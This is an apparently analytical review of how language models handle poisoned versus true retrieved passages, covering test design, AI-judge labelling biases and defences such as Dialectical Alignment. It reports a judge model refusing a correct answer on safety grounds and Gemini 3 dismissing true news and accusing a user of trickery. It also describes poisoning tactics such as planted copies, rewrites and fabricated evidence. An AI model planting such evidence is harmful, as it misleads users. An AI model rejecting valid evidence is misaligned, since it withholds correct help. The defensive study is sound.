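|---|---|---|---|
| A true fact the model already knows | In autumn 2019, a passage places Brady at the Patriots | Patriots | Abstaining despite good evidence |
| A true fact the model gets wrong | A passage gives Michigan as Brady's university, but the model remembers Ohio State | Michigan | Clinging to a mistake |
| A fact newer than the cutoff | In autumn 2020, a passage reports his move to Tampa Bay | Tampa Bay | Rejecting news |
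| An authorised counterfactual edit | An operator's football game places him in Chicago | Chicago, within the game | Overruling a legitimate premise |

Known facts alone give a very flattering picture. Let m be the share of questions the model knows, a its accuracy with true passages on those questions, and u its accuracy with true passages on the others. Then

true-passage accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × u.

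Only *u* measures whether the model learns anything from a passage. Huang and colleagues define *u* as a separate probability, but their main score combines it with *a*.

A model that has lost the ability to update can still score perfectly on a test limited to facts it already knows. If a developer trained GPT-5.1 so heavily against poison that it ignored every passage and answered from memory, a would be 1 and u would be 0. Its true-passage accuracy would be 100% on the 1,422 earlier questions that it knew, because the probe selected questions it gets right. It would be 77.9% on all 1,825 earlier questions and 4.6% on the later ones. Without this training, the model scored 92.3% on the earlier questions and 86.9% on the later ones.

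Adding a few new facts to such a test hardly helps if the developer reports only the average score. With 900 known facts and 100 new ones, the same useless model would still score at least 90%. This matters for judging any claim that a defence preserves updating, including the one based on Yang and colleagues' in-context editing test of Dialectical Alignment.

The test should still include facts the model already knows. Verify led GPT-5.1 to give many fewer correct answers even though the passages were true, and the drop on questions it could already answer shows that lack of knowledge was not the cause.

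Tests that use facts newer than a model's cutoff need new facts regularly. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as that model's reliable knowledge cutoff. FutureBench's last events were two months earlier, so all 3,629 of its questions concern events before the model's cutoff. Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions, to compare models on the same material, and reporting results on new ones separately.

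Some of these new facts should replace old ones, because replacing an answer a model already has is harder than adding one it lacks. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and platform rules. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* decision, which for 40 years had required courts to defer to federal agencies. In trials, four open models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time. When told to follow an outdated document, they gave up between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the field. The newer GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

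For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the outdated document and the question fixed and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document was still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The model could use an end date it was given, but it rarely worked out from the dates alone that the document had expired.

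Authorised edits need their own scoring key and a prompt that makes clear they are authorised. According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, the model may rely on its training data instead of a premise in the prompt, such as that crabs are fictional, so developers should state that the supplied context is the only trusted source. If the prompt lacks such a statement, the model's failure to adopt an edit is not evidence that a defence has made it too resistant to context.

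Tests of edits should also include questions about neighbouring facts. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that an earlier system, which learned to choose demonstrations from a reward only for successful edits, discarded the demonstrations that protect neighbouring facts. With that system, Llama 3.2 3B kept 41.0% of those facts. A new system, whose reward also penalised damage to neighbouring facts and failures on paraphrases, raised this to 63.4% and increased edit success from 87.1% to 91.1%.

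### Rejection of true recent news

Few cases of deployed models rejecting true news in their context are well documented, and the best known involve one model, Gemini 3. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it in November 2025, a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the model kept responding that it was still 2024 and that Karpathy was trying to trick it, even after he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results.

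That was a single conversation, but other users reported similar reasoning. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how the model decided to treat a newsletter about recent AI events as fiction while editing it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, quotes reasoning in which the model calls genuine search results "almost certainly simulated", though the user who posted it found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. The evidence is therefore better for suspicious reasoning than for wrong answers, and a test that labels only final answers would mostly miss the problem. A commenter wondered whether training against prompt injection had caused the suspicion, but nobody has shown this.

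A more widely reported failure had a different cause. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT and Perplexity told a *Wired* journalist that the capture had not happened. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the chatbots had failed to search, so they had no true passage to reject. Retrieval tests should record whether a search took place, so that developers don't try to fix a failure to search by training the model to trust its context more.

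A model that can't search can still avoid denying claims it can't check. For example, Anthropic instructs Claude Fable 5.1 to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff that it can't verify. In a no-context probe, such a response would count as an abstention.

### Several passages and their order

FutureBench supplies one passage at a time, but a search usually returns several, and their number and order both affect the result. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer from memory with a false one less often, 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%. But Claude Opus's accuracy with correct documents fell from 93.9% to 84.3%. Results from tests with one passage are therefore not comparable to results from tests with five.

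*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measures order effects in the most detail. It estimates how much each passage contributed to a response by adding that passage to every possible subset of the others and averaging the change in the response's log-probability. The responses were summaries that should have drawn on every passage. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized documents about different people or things with the same name, the first passage supplied 69.0% of the total contribution. Equal use would have given it roughly a third, since there were about three passages per question. The first passage's share was 38.4% when the passages differed in level of detail and 35.0% when they differed in viewpoint, compared with roughly a fifth under equal use.

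Uneven use of passages in a summary seems to be connected to wrong answers to factual questions, though the two are different problems. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations towards the average of those that each passage produced alone raised its accuracy from 27.5% to 35.4% on conflicts involving misinformation, and from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicts between older and newer claims. Better models have less room to improve, but GPT-5, the best of the seven tested, still reached only 61.5% on misinformation.

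Putting the passages in random order did not stop the first one from dominating. Shuffling makes a test fairer on average, since true and false passages then come first equally often, but each answer still depends on the order the model received. It is better to ask every question at least twice, with the false passage first and then last, and to report adoption for each position along with the share of questions on which the answer changes. A 50% adoption rate alone could mean that the model adopts the false answer on half the questions wherever the false passage appears, or that it does so on every question when the false passage comes first and on none when it comes last.

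## Labelling answers with AI feedback

To change how a model treats passages, a developer needs thousands of training examples, each labelled with the answer the model should prefer. People can label them, but this is slow and expensive. With AI feedback, a language model provides the labels instead.

### From human labels to AI labels

AI feedback entered alignment training with Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2022. They wrote a list of principles, had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and used AI judgements to collect preference data. A year later, researchers at Google studied RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a language model picks the better of two answers in place of a human labeller. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, RLAIF did about as well as training on human preferences.

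Much of that early work aimed to make models helpful and harmless. A judge can usually identify an insulting answer from the text alone, but labelling answers for this purpose requires outside facts, such as whether Brady has changed teams, and the judge has a knowledge cutoff too.

A language model can do several jobs in building the data:

- It can write true and false passages in the same style, as Gemini 3 Flash did for FutureBench.
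- It can sample candidate answers. The model in training usually does this itself, so that the data contain its own mistakes.
- It can grade each answer against a key that holds the right one.
- It can compare two answers without a key and pick the better one.
- It can rewrite answers in natural prose. Yang and colleagues had one model turn stilted "step 1, step 2" answers into readable text and another, GLM-4, do the grading, so that no model graded its own writing.

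### From one question to two preference pairs

For example, a model trained up to the summer of 2019 gets the earlier question about Brady's team in two prompts, one with a true passage and one with a false passage. Both prompts include the date and the source of the passage, and the model gives two answers to each.

| Date and passage in the prompt | Sampled answer | Judge's verdict | Place in the pair |
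|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020: Tampa Bay's website reports that Brady has signed | Tampa Bay | Right | Preferred |
| The same | Patriots | Wrong | Rejected |
| Autumn 2019: a fan forum reports that Brady has signed with Chicago | Patriots | Right | Preferred |
| The same | Chicago | Wrong | Rejected |

The Tampa Bay pair rewards following the passage when it conflicts with memory, and the Chicago pair rewards the opposite. If the training set contained only pairs like the Tampa Bay one, the model could fit every example by always following the passage. If it contained only pairs like the Chicago one, the model could fit them all by always answering from memory. With both kinds present, neither rule fits every example, so the model has to use something else in the prompt.

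If every passage dated 2020 is true and every passage dated 2019 is false, the model can learn the wrong rule, which is to trust any passage dated 2020. The developer should therefore add the Chicago post to a prompt dated 2020, with an answer that admits doubt marked as preferred, and add true reports of other transfers to prompts dated 2019.

A pair also requires one right and one wrong answer. If a model follows false passages 90% of the time, two samples will include one of each in only 18% of cases, and eight samples in 57%. In *RIMS*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this by showing the model the right answer along with the retrieved documents and asking it to reason towards that answer. If the response reaches the right answer, they use it as the preferred one. The rejected one is the model's ordinary answer, given without seeing the right answer. The ordinary answer may also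 be right, so a developer who copies this method should grade both.

### A judge with an answer key

With an answer key, a judge only has to check whether an answer agrees with the key, but some judges' memory still affects their grades. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in four question sets with wrong ones and had 13 models grade answers by the altered keys. A judge that followed the key would be as accurate as before. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 percentage points, depending on the questions and the kind of replacement, while GPT-5's never fell by more than 2.8.

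The test closest to a real update replaced answers in the key for FreshQA, a dataset with many facts that change, with plausible alternatives. GPT-4o accepted 96.9% of the answers that matched the original key, but only 79.9% of those that matched the altered one. It correctly rejected 99.1% of non-matching answers under the original key and 99.3% under the altered one.

These figures show what would happen to a balanced training set. Let the original key stand for a false passage, where the right answer agrees with the judge's memory, and the altered key for a true update, where it doesn't. If the judge's two verdicts in a pair are independent, then out of 1,000 possible pairs of each kind, GPT-4o would correctly label

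- 0.969 × 0.991 × 1,000 ≈ 960 pairs that teach resistance, and
- 0.799 × 0.993 × 1,000 ≈ 793 pairs that teach updating.

Nearly all the missing updating pairs would be missing because the judge marked both answers wrong, so the training set would lean towards resistance even though few of its labels were false. With GPT-5 as judge, the counts would be 1,000 and 993, so using a strong recent model with an answer key nearly removes the imbalance.

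Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, are more pessimistic about AI grading. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.79, against 0.90 between the humans. In one example, a passage said that people can treat toothache at home, with sandpaper and motor oil among other things, and the expected answer was simply "Yes". GPT-4o marked as incorrect an answer that repeated the passage, because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues suspect that newer models may be worse judges, since GPT-5.2 also had trouble setting its memory aside when answering questions. But they tested GPT-5.2 only on answering, so Lee and colleagues' test of GPT-5 as a grader is more direct evidence.

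The judges in the study by Lee and colleagues followed the key more often on fast-changing facts than on stable ones. The facts most at risk are therefore long-settled ones that eventually change, such as the *Chevron* decision, which was overturned after 40 years. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key helped a little. Asking it to reason first cut its loss from 8.4 to 2.1 points with plausible replacements on FreshQA, but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions. Real updates are seldom as absurd as random replacements, so asking for reasoning would probably help more than it hurts here.

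Judges can also be too strict for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge with an official answer key agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly failed 10.8%, often because the answer was right but less specific than the key, and wrongly passed 0.9%. A judge could similarly fail an answer that accepts a passage while noting some doubt.

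### A judge without a key

Without an answer key, a judge has only its own memory and whatever evidence the developer shows it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) used two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2 3B, to judge which claims another model should learn. For some claims, the prompt included a source sentence and described it as correct. The table gives the share of each kind of claim that the judges accepted.

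| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| False, about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True and new, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True and new, without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Update of a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update of a known fact, without a source | 4% | 1% |

These judges accepted few falsehoods, but they also rejected every true update that lacked a source and most that had one. Such a judge would label most answers that accept Brady's move to Tampa Bay as the result of poisoning.

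The figures for updates probably exaggerate the problem. Metales and Grabenheinrich took their "updates" from CounterFact, the collection of deliberately false facts, and declared them true for the experiment. The judges may have accepted fewer of these than they would real updates, which are usually more plausible. But a surprising real update can look much like a false one to a judge with no record of the event.

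The opposite failure occurs when the judge accepts the poisoned context. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four judges on false claims about invented people, which the judges could not check from memory. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were responding to how often a claim appeared and had no evidence of whether it was true.

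Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies better, but only when a note identified them. It accepted 76% of the claims after three copies, and none when a note explained that all three came from one wire story. It accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when a note said that these were rewrites of one story, which an attacker who plants rewrites will not disclose.

Claims about real facts are harder to plant, but fabricated evidence can still mislead stronger models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly identified 96.0% of realistic misinformation when it saw no fabricated evidence. Its accuracy fell to 63.6% with evidence from the first round of the attack and to 58.8% with evidence from the second. So a judge that reads the same passage as the model in training can make the same mistake and reward the model's wrong answer.

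### How errors on recent facts skew the pairs

A low overall error rate can hide either failure. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs with true passages and 1,000 with false ones, and 200 of the true passages report events after the judge's cutoff. The judge has no answer key, must pick a winner in every pair, and picks the wrong one in 100 pairs, or 5%.

If the 100 errors are spread evenly, only 10 of the 200 recent pairs reward the wrong answer. If they all fall on recent facts, half of the recent pairs reward accepting the news and half reward rejecting it, so on average the model learns nothing from them about recent events. If the overall error rate were 7.5% and all the errors still fell on recent facts, 150 of the 200 pairs would reward rejection. The model would then learn to distrust news even though 92.5% of all the training labels were correct.

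In general, let e be the overall error rate, s the share of pairs about recent facts, and c the share of all errors that fall on them. Then

error rate on recent pairs = c × e / s.

If more than half of the recent pairs are mislabelled, they train the model to do the opposite of what the developer wants. In the example, s is 0.1, so an overall error rate above 5% is enough to cause this if every error falls on a recent fact.

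The other 800 pairs with true passages would still teach the model to accept corrections to older facts, so a test without recent news would miss the damage.

### Style, length and authorship

Even when the verdicts are correct, a model can learn something other than the facts from preference pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained new facts into a model's weights with pairs that preferred a gold answer to the model's own. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually right and differed from the gold ones mainly in length and wording. The model learned to avoid its own style, along with some correct answers, and its accuracy did not improve.

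Yamamoto and Kawahara had a judge find the pairs that differed only in style, then reversed those pairs and weighted them to cancel the effect of style. If p is the share of pairs with a factual difference, the weight is p / (1 − p). For example, if two of five pairs differ factually, each of the three reversed pairs gets a weight of 2/3, and the net pull towards the gold style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This version did improve accuracy.

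Their experiments concerned memory, but preference pairs about passages have a similar weakness. An answer that rejects a passage often explains why, while an answer that accepts one can be a single line. If the preferred answers are consistently longer, the model may learn to write longer answers instead of checking passages more carefully. Rewriting both answers in a pair to the same form and length removes most of this difference.

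Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, seems to be a smaller problem than researchers first thought. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how often judges chose their own inferior answers with how often they chose another model's equally inferior answers to the same questions. On average, uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. But on one set of everyday requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points.

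Author labels can bias a judge model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models judged material that carried no writing style. It returned when a label named the judge as the author, whether or not the label was true. Developers should therefore remove authors' names before grading. Using a different model as judge helps less with factual errors, because two models with the same training cutoff lack the same news.

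### Comparing the remedies

A dated answer key is the most reliable remedy where a developer can build one. It lists each answer with the period in which it held, such as the Patriots until March 2020 and Tampa Bay from then on. A program reads the date from the prompt and gives the judge the answer for that date, so the event needn't be in the judge's training data. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) compiles 225 such facts, each with an outdated and a current value, from records such as company filings and drug labels. A developer can do the same for news, but not easily for open-ended questions.

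Answer keys also go out of date, and a missing end date does not prove that an answer still holds. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), LLM judges decided whether a document was still current. They caught fewer outdated documents when the prompt truthfully added that no replacement was on record. It is safer to leave out such statements and check the date again.

Search can supply information that an answer key lacks. It improved the accuracy of the models tested by Walters and colleagues by 27 to 42 percentage points when they checked claims about recent changes. The benefit is smaller when the facts are older and the judge is already good. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), judges chose between long answers, one of which contained planted errors. Search raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o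 judge from 63% to 81%, but that of a judge with a more careful prompt only from 78% to 80%.

The judge's accuracy also depends on how it searches. In August 2026, one model searched once, opened no page and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Across the models that Walters and colleagues tested, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model read only search snippets and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Putting the right page directly in the prompt worked even better in a test of 50 claims about sport, cutting Gemma 4 31B's false endorsements from 14 to none.

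The developer should also ask the labelling model about the change itself, with a question such as "Has Brady changed teams since 2019?" rather than "Which answer is better?" Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, found that models with search could nearly always tell that a person had died when asked directly. When a request only depended on that fact, such as a request for people to invite to write a foreword, accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower, even at high reasoning effort.

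A judge that searches the open web may find the attacker's pages. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested a rule that accepted a disputed claim if a trusted source repeated it. When nobody could forge the sources, 23 of every 1,000 claims learned were false, compared with about 41 for the judge alone. When an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the false claims about known facts, the figure rose to 65. Showing the judge only one report from each chain of copies helps. In the largest test by Metales and colleagues, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from at least 57% to 9% for plain copies and to 34% for rewrites with invented details. It also lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 points.

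Using several judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three judges each err independently on 20% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If all three err on the same pairs because they share an outdated memory, the majority vote is still wrong on 20%. Walters and colleagues found that when one model failed a question, the others were often more likely to fail it too. Disagreement among judges can still identify pairs that a person should check, but agreement on a recent fact is weak evidence that the label is right.

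Human checks work best when the checkers can consult the relevant documents. In the study by Findeis and colleagues, human annotators picked the accurate answer only about 77% of the time, excluding ties. The two people who checked the judge in *Beyond Case Law* had the official answers and the relevant laws, and the task needed no specialised legal training. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.88.

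The choice of pairs to check matters as much. In the example with 2,000 pairs, a random sample of 100 would include only about ten of the 200 recent ones. If the judge's error rate on recent facts were 20%, the standard error of the estimate would be about 13 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Checking 100 recent pairs instead would reduce it to 4 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses estimates of a judge's error rates to correct the judge's average scores, and allows different rates for different groups of questions. Corrected averages are enough for reporting a test result, but in a training set the individual labels have to be right. If the sample shows many errors on recent facts, the developer therefore has to label those pairs again.

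## Dialectical Alignment: fine-tuning on selected reasoning

Yang and colleagues were the first to treat resistance to poison and openness to updates as a single training problem. Their method, Dialectical Alignment (2024), is based on the idea that different prompts suit different mixes of true and false passages. They find the best prompt for each mix and collect the answers it produces. They then fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller set of examples) to give those answers without the special prompt.

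### Questions, passages and models

Each item in the data has a question, a right and a wrong answer, one or two true passages, and five false ones. One question asks whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion, both in Istanbul, are in the same neighbourhood. The true passages place the mosque in Laleli and the mansion in Ortaköy, so a model has to combine them to reach the answer "no". Each false passage states directly that the buildings are neighbours.

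The questions come from HotpotQA, MS-MARCO and Natural Questions, the same datasets that Zou and colleagues had attacked. Yang and colleagues used 300 questions to compare prompts and build the training data, and another 300 for testing. They varied the number of false passages from zero to five, included or left out the true passages, and placed the true ones first or last. They ran everything at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a model's word choice more random). GLM-4 marked every answer as right or wrong against the answer key.

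Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, and TinyDolphin, which has 1.1 billion parameters and which they treat as unaligned. At temperature 0.1 and without any passage, Mistral correctly answered 49.43% of the questions from HotpotQA, 60.82% of those from Natural Questions and 77.08% of those from MS-MARCO. TinyDolphin answered between 15% and 24% correctly.

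### Five prompting paths

Yang and colleagues call each way of prompting a path:

- "Base" supplies the passages and asks for a short answer based on them.
- "Tips" adds one sentence, which warns that the passages might be correct or incorrect.
- "Base CoT" keeps the warning and tells the model to think step by step. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.
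- "CoT-NoPK" sets three steps: judge the passages from what you know, decide whether to use them, and answer.
- "CoT-PK" makes the model recall its prior knowledge first. The model lists the key concepts in the question, then writes what it knows about each one, and only then reads the passages and follows the same three steps.

Under CoT-PK, a model asked about Brady's team would first write out its stored information about Brady, including that he plays for the Patriots. This note would be in its context when it processed a passage saying he had moved to Tampa Bay or Chicago.

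The table shows Mistral's percentage accuracy on HotpotQA at temperature 0.1 for the simplest and the most elaborate path. When true and false passages appear together, the true ones come last.

| Passages in the prompt | Base | CoT-PK |
|---|---|---|
| True only | 86.46 | 25.45 |
| True and one false | 34.74 | 26.42 |
| True and two false | 20.61 | 26.67 |
| True and five false | 6.19 | 23.53 |
| One false only | 3.00 | 26.92 |
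| Five false only | 1.01 | 24.14 |

On the Base path, Mistral's answers followed almost any passage it was given. A single false passage cut its accuracy to 3.00%, although it could answer nearly half of these questions with no passage. CoT-PK was much more resistant when most passages were false, but its accuracy stayed at around 25% whatever the passages contained, so true passages didn't raise it.

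Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model recalling its own knowledge first and then not changing its answer, but a model that simply answered from memory would have scored about 49%. The gap is wider on MS-MARCO, where Mistral scored 77.08% from memory alone and 16.28% under CoT-PK with true passages. The long procedure must have made Mistral miss many questions that it could answer when asked directly.

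One reason may be that some answers were left out of the calculation. If each question set contributed 100 test questions, as most of Mistral's figures suggest, then 86.46% can only be 83 out of 96, and 25.45% can only be 14 out of 55. Nearly half of the CoT-PK answers therefore seem to be missing, perhaps because GLM-4 returned no usable verdict on them. If all the missing answers were failures, the true accuracy would be 14%.

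The one-sentence warning in Tips sometimes helped. With true passages and one false one, it raised Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.74% to 50.00%, but it made no difference on Natural Questions. With only a single false passage, it raised accuracy on HotpotQA to just 6.12%. The warning also changed the effect of passage order. With two false passages on HotpotQA, moving the true passages from last to first lowered accuracy from 20.61% to 9.78% on the Base path, but raised it from 17.20% to 26.74% under Tips.

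### From paths to training examples

No path did well at both tasks, so Yang and colleagues chose among them based on the mix of passages in the prompt. They used answers from the four paths without recall when the prompt contained true passages and at most one false one, and answers from CoT-PK when it contained two or more false passages or no true ones. Mistral generated all the answers, because TinyDolphin's were too inaccurate to train on, even for TinyDolphin itself. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the answers into natural prose.

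The finished dataset has 9,012 examples. In each one, the prompt is the plain Base prompt, with no warning, and the target is the rewritten answer from the chosen path. The model thus learns to give under a plain prompt the answer that Mistral gave under a more elaborate one. This is supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer. The loss is small when the model gives each token of the target a high probability.

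To save memory, Yang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W fixed and trains a small correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 65,536 in total.

Yang and colleagues knew which passages were false when they built the data, and their selection rule uses that information. A model in ordinary use does not have it. The model has to work out from the passage and its memory whether to follow the passage, as some training examples do, or answer from recall, as others do.

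The rule also selects a reasoning path without ensuring that its answer is correct. CoT-PK was right on only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions, so a developer who copies the method should discard every answer that the judge marks as wrong. Otherwise, most of the examples meant to teach resistance on such questions would teach wrong answers.

A correct final answer can come with bad reasoning. In the training example that Yang and colleagues print, the question is whether fruits are a good source of potassium. The target answer is yes, supported by a quotation it attributes to "the provided context" and potassium figures it attributes to the US Department of Agriculture. Neither the quotation nor the figures appear in the passages printed with the question. Training on such targets could teach a model to reject poisoned context by inventing evidence.

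The false passages in that example are also crude. Two are set in an "alternate universe", and one of these attributes potassium to "extraterrestrial fungi". A model can learn to spot such text without learning how to recognize a forged news report.

The Base prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, but many of the training targets contradict them. A model trained this way might also depart from the supplied text when a user wants an answer based on it, such as a summary of an unusual lease. Yang and colleagues did not test for this.

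### Updating after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues measured updating by giving the models only true passages. The table gives percent accuracy on the Base path before fine-tuning and percent accuracy afterwards.

| Model and temperature | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 0.1 | 86.46 → 89.58 | 89.80 → 89.47 | 88.54 → 94.79 |
| Mistral, 0.7 | 93.81 → 89.36 | 88.54 → 89.58 | 87.91 → 93.20 |
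| TinyDolphin, 0.1 | 50.60 → 43.67 | 51.35 → 50.19 | 49.43 → 43.20 |
| TinyDolphin, 0.7 | 29.82 → 23.90 | 20.83 → 19.30 | 27.03 → 20.00 |

Mistral's scores rose in four cases and fell in two, with an average gain of about two points. The rise from 86.46% to 89.58% probably amounts to three questions, so these figures are good evidence against a large loss but not evidence of a gain. TinyDolphin lost between one and seven points of accuracy in all six cases. In the drop from 27.03% to 20.00%, it lost about a quarter of its correct answers.

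TinyDolphin's losses may partly come from training targets that relied on facts Mistral had learned and TinyDolphin had not. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised targets beyond a model's own knowledge drive hallucination. The most effective remedy it tested was rewriting the targets to keep only claims that the model could consistently recall. TinyDolphin was instead trained on thousands of answers that used Mistral's knowledge to overrule a passage. It may have learned to contradict passages even when it lacked the correct answer, though Yang and colleagues did not check this.

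The test, which Yang and colleagues call in-context knowledge editing, is also easier than its name suggests. None of the questions was chosen because a fact had changed, and Mistral already knew between 49% and 77% of the answers. The scores still give a rough minimum for how often the fine-tuned model correctly answered the other questions, which it could only do by using the passages. Even if it correctly answered every HotpotQA question whose answer Mistral already knew, it must have answered at least 79% of the others correctly to reach 89.58% overall. On MS-MARCO, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 54%.

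After fine-tuning, Mistral could therefore still use a true passage to answer questions it could not answer correctly from memory. The results do not separate questions where the model had no answer from those where it was confident in a wrong one, as in the Brady case.

### Resistance after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues report a 20% improvement in defence. They presumably mean percentage points, since a 20% relative gain on an accuracy of 3% would be less than one point. Even a 20-point gain would raise Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with one false passage only from 3% to about 23%, less than half its accuracy with no passage.

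Accuracy also makes it hard to tell how much harm the poison did. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, object that ordinary accuracy counts errors caused by misleading evidence together with errors the model would have made anyway. Like Lai and Huang, they therefore look separately at questions the model answers correctly without retrieval. Mistral scores 3% on HotpotQA with one false passage, but it would have got about half the questions wrong anyway. A change in accuracy after training could also come from better protection of known answers or from new guesses on unknown ones, and the scores that Yang and colleagues report don't separate the two.

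The improvement was largest where false passages outnumbered true ones or appeared alone, which suggests the model may have learned a shortcut. Each question had one or two true passages and up to five false ones, so any answer shared by three or more passages was wrong. A model could fit many of the training examples by distrusting answers that many passages agreed on. This is an inference from the design, since Yang and colleagues never tested a prompt with many true passages.

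A little distrust of how many passages support a claim would be healthy, since copies sway answering models, as they did the judges that Metales and colleagues tested. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), independent evidence changed Llama 3.1 70B's answers more often than paraphrases of the same evidence when there were only one or two passages, but the paraphrases became more persuasive as the number of passages grew. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model tested preferred repeated information even when the repetition added no new source.

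But a model that has learned the opposite rule would fail on major news. After Brady's move, a search would return many true reports naming Tampa Bay, and a model trained on this data could mistake them for an attack. A developer can remove the shortcut by adding prompts with five true passages and prompts with five false ones, so that the number of passages that agree no longer predicts the right answer.

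Yang and colleagues found that, with false passages alone, TinyDolphin kept an accuracy of about 5%, while Mistral fell almost to zero. They infer that alignment training makes a model rely more on its input, and that this can outweigh a larger model's better memory. But the two models differ in size, training data and alignment, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. TinyDolphin also made poorer use of true passages, answering only about half of those questions correctly at temperature 0.1. A model that uses passages poorly will also follow false ones less often. A researcher would need to compare the same model before and after alignment training to isolate its effect.

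The abstract of Dialectical Alignment describes both a supervised dataset and a preference dataset, with alignment on each, but the reported experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning. Supervised examples include the answer the model should give but no tempting wrong answer marked as worse, so the paper leaves open whether preference pairs would have preserved the smaller model's ability to update its knowledge from context.

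### RW-Steering and the first bad passage

A later method asks how a model should behave when the share of bad passages is unknown. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, begin with a description of what untrained models do, which they borrow from research on animal learning. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to associate the two, and the association grows fastest while the food is still a surprise. The Rescorla–Wagner model, from the 1970s, expresses this as

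ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ (λ − Vᵢ − γ Σ Vⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the strength of the association with stimulus i and the sum runs over all other stimuli j. The symbol λ stands for the greatest total strength possible, αᵢ for how noticeable the stimulus is, β for the speed of learning, and γ for how much the other stimuli count.

Wang and colleagues reinterpret Vᵢ as the probability that a language model bases its answer on passages of type i. These probabilities add up to about 1, and λ is 1. The bracket then equals (1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ), and the formula reduces to

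ΔVᵢ = k (1 − Vᵢ),

with k constant as long as the total number of passages stays about the same. (The paper puts 1 − γ in the denominator of k, which looks like a slip, but the shape of the curve is the same because the researchers fit the constant to data.)

If k is 0.25 and a prompt starts with no false passages, adding one raises the influence of falsehood from 0 to 25%, a second raises it to 44%, and a third to 58%. Each addition has less effect than the one before, so an attacker gains the most from the first planted passage. This is compatible with the finding that models favour repeated claims, because later passages still add to the total.

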